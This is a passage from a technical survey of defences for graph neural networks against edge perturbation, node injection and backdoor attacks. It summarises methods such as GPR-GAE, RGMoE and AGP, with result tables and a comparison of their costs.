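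Random changes are also useful for training a repair model. GPR-GAE, the model in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* that outperformed adversarial training, learns to turn randomly altered graphs back into the clean one. Its target is the clean graph and not a class label, so the wrong-label problem doesn't arise and the training budget can be large. At test time the model makes the repair gradually:

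$$G^{(t+1)}=G^{(t)}+\alpha\big(f(G^{(t)})-G^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $f$ is the repair model and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the proposed repair made in each step. The process settles on a stable graph if training went well enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the clean graph. GPR-GAE still needs a clean training graph and handles only edge changes.

### A mixture of experts for three kinds of attack

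Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, aim to cover backdoor attacks as well as edge changes and injected nodes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a small pattern of nodes, called a trigger, to some training nodes and gives those training nodes a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger is attached to another node, which the model then gives the same label.

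Their model, RGMoE, contains up to 48 small GCNs called experts, and a router that picks a sixth of them for each node. They noticed that in an ordinary model of this type, about 20% of the experts already resisted a backdoor attack, but the router seldom chose them. RGMoE trains in two phases:

1. Train the experts to rely on different neighbours. For each expert, estimate how much information each neighbour contributes to a node's representation, and penalise pairs of experts whose estimates are too similar.
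2. Find the nodes on which the experts disagree most, with disagreement more than one standard deviation above the average. Retrain the router on these nodes using the experts' average prediction as the label, optionally with less weight on the class the model originally predicted.

Suppose a node has three neighbours, and two experts have contribution estimates of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for them. The cosine similarity of the estimates is only 0.26. If the first neighbour is forged, it affects the first expert strongly but the second hardly at all.

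The table shows the share of backdoor attacks that succeeded (lower is better) and accuracy under the other attacks (higher is better). The edge attack is PR-BCD with a 10% budget.

| Test | Plain GCN | Best other defence | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, OGB-arXiv | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Accuracy, edge changes, OGB-arXiv | 34.5% | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| Accuracy, edge changes, Cora | 56.0% | 66.9% | 64.9% |
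| Accuracy, injected nodes, OGB-arXiv | 58.8% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, injected nodes, Cora | 69.8% | 80.5% | 80.6% |

RGMoE is excellent against backdoors but much weaker against edge changes. On OGB-arXiv, a plain GCN loses 30 points under the edge attack, and RGMoE recovers about five of them. On Cora, Soft Median did better than RGMoE at every budget tested.

Of the other defences in the table, RIGBD works best against the backdoor. It relies on random edge dropping and flags nodes whose predictions vary unusually when edges are removed. Yuan and colleagues' noise-based DRAGON, listed in these tests as DP-MoE, came second against injected nodes on OGB-arXiv. But it let 84% of the same backdoor attacks succeed, so noise that helps against one threat can be almost useless against another.

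RGMoE trains directly on the poisoned graph, so it needs neither a clean copy nor examples of the attack. It assumes that enough experts are unaffected by the attack and that the affected experts disagree with them. With only 12 experts, one backdoor attack succeeded more than 25% of the time on three of the four datasets. How much each of the two training phases matters also depends on the attack. On OGB-arXiv, training diverse experts without retraining the router cut the success rate of one backdoor attack to 2.0% but left that of another at 78.7%.

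Feng and colleagues report no adaptive attack on RGMoE. An obvious one would optimise the forged edges against all the experts at once, so that they all make the same mistake and there is no disagreement between them to reveal it.

### Adversarial prompts for pre-trained models

*Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* widens the set of perturbations. Its method, AGP, applies prompt tuning to a GNN pre-trained on two million molecules. AGP learns a final classifier and adds prompts to the node features at every layer, not just the input. The prompts and classifier together have 2.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would adjust.

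During training, an attack called JointPGD runs the PGD searches for features and edges together. To limit the edge changes, it keeps only the highest-scoring flips after each step. The prompts then train to lower the loss on the altered graph and on the original, and to make the two predictions agree. (The printed formula for limiting the features has its bounds the wrong way round and would set every change to $-\epsilon$. The correct version is $\max(-\epsilon,\min(E,\epsilon))$ for each entry $E$.)

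A theorem in the same work shows that suitable prompts can cancel any combination of feature and edge noise. If the attacker adds $E_x$ to the features, the prompt $-E_x$ removes it. But this prompt depends on the noise, which the defender doesn't know. The theorem therefore shows that a correction exists for each attack, but it doesn't show that training will find a rule that corrects new attacks.

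The tests used seven molecular datasets and measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Average over seven datasets | Full fine-tuning | Best other method | AGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attack | 64.4% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| Combined attack | 57.4% | 58.5% | 68.9% |

AGP trained on combined attacks also scored 73.3% on clean data, while full fine-tuning scored 71.9%. None of the other methods was designed to resist attacks, so the table doesn't show how AGP compares with random noise or other forms of adversarial training.

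The edge budget is very large for molecules. Molecules in BACE, one of the datasets, average about 34 atoms and 37 bonds, and the attack could change 40% of the edges, or about 15 bonds. Changing that many bonds produces a different molecule, whose true properties may well differ. Training the model to keep the old label is then an extreme case of the problem Li and colleagues describe.

AGP needs as much knowledge of the attack as other adversarial training does. The AGP researchers also seem to have trained separate versions for feature, edge and combined attacks, so the results may not show that one version withstands all three. They criticise Song and colleagues' earlier method for using hand-made rules to recognise forged edges, although Song and colleagues had themselves warned against relying on "artificially defined properties". AGP avoids such rules, but it was tested on attacks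 from the same PGD family as those used in its training.

### Cost compared with random noise

Random feature noise adds little computation to ordinary training. All four main methods in this section add much more, at different stages.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work per prediction | Attacks aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature noise | Drawing random numbers | None, or drawing random numbers | Yes, against GRAND |
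| GOOD-AT | Up to 20 PGD attacks and 20 detectors | Checking every edge with every detector | Two, neither very strong |
| DiffSP | A diffusion model | Usually 4–6 denoising steps over all pairs of nodes | None |
| RGMoE | Up to 48 experts and a router | About nine GCNs' worth of computation instead of one | None |
| AGP | A gradient search in every update after a warm-up | Small prompt modules | PGD, as in training |

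Methods that handle all pairs of nodes scale poorly to large graphs. DiffSP's running time grows with the square of the number of nodes, so OGB-arXiv would take about 3,900 times as long as Cora. Li and colleagues left large graphs out of their tests because most attacks and defences don't scale to them. JointPGD also considers all pairs, which is easy for a molecule with 34 atoms and 561 pairs but not for a large network. RGMoE's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges, and it ran on OGB-arXiv.

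Li and colleagues directly compared GOOD-AT, a detection method, with GRAND, which hides random features, using Mujkanovic and colleagues' published attacks on Cora. On the scale used, a network that ignores edges scores 0, a model that never makes a mistake scores 1, and a GCN that lost no accuracy under attack would score 0.61. In the evasion tests, GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the eight sets of attacked graphs, and GRAND between 0.41 and 0.44. GOOD-AT thus kept more accuracy, but one of the sets contained attacks designed specifically against GRAND and none contained attacks designed against GOOD-AT.
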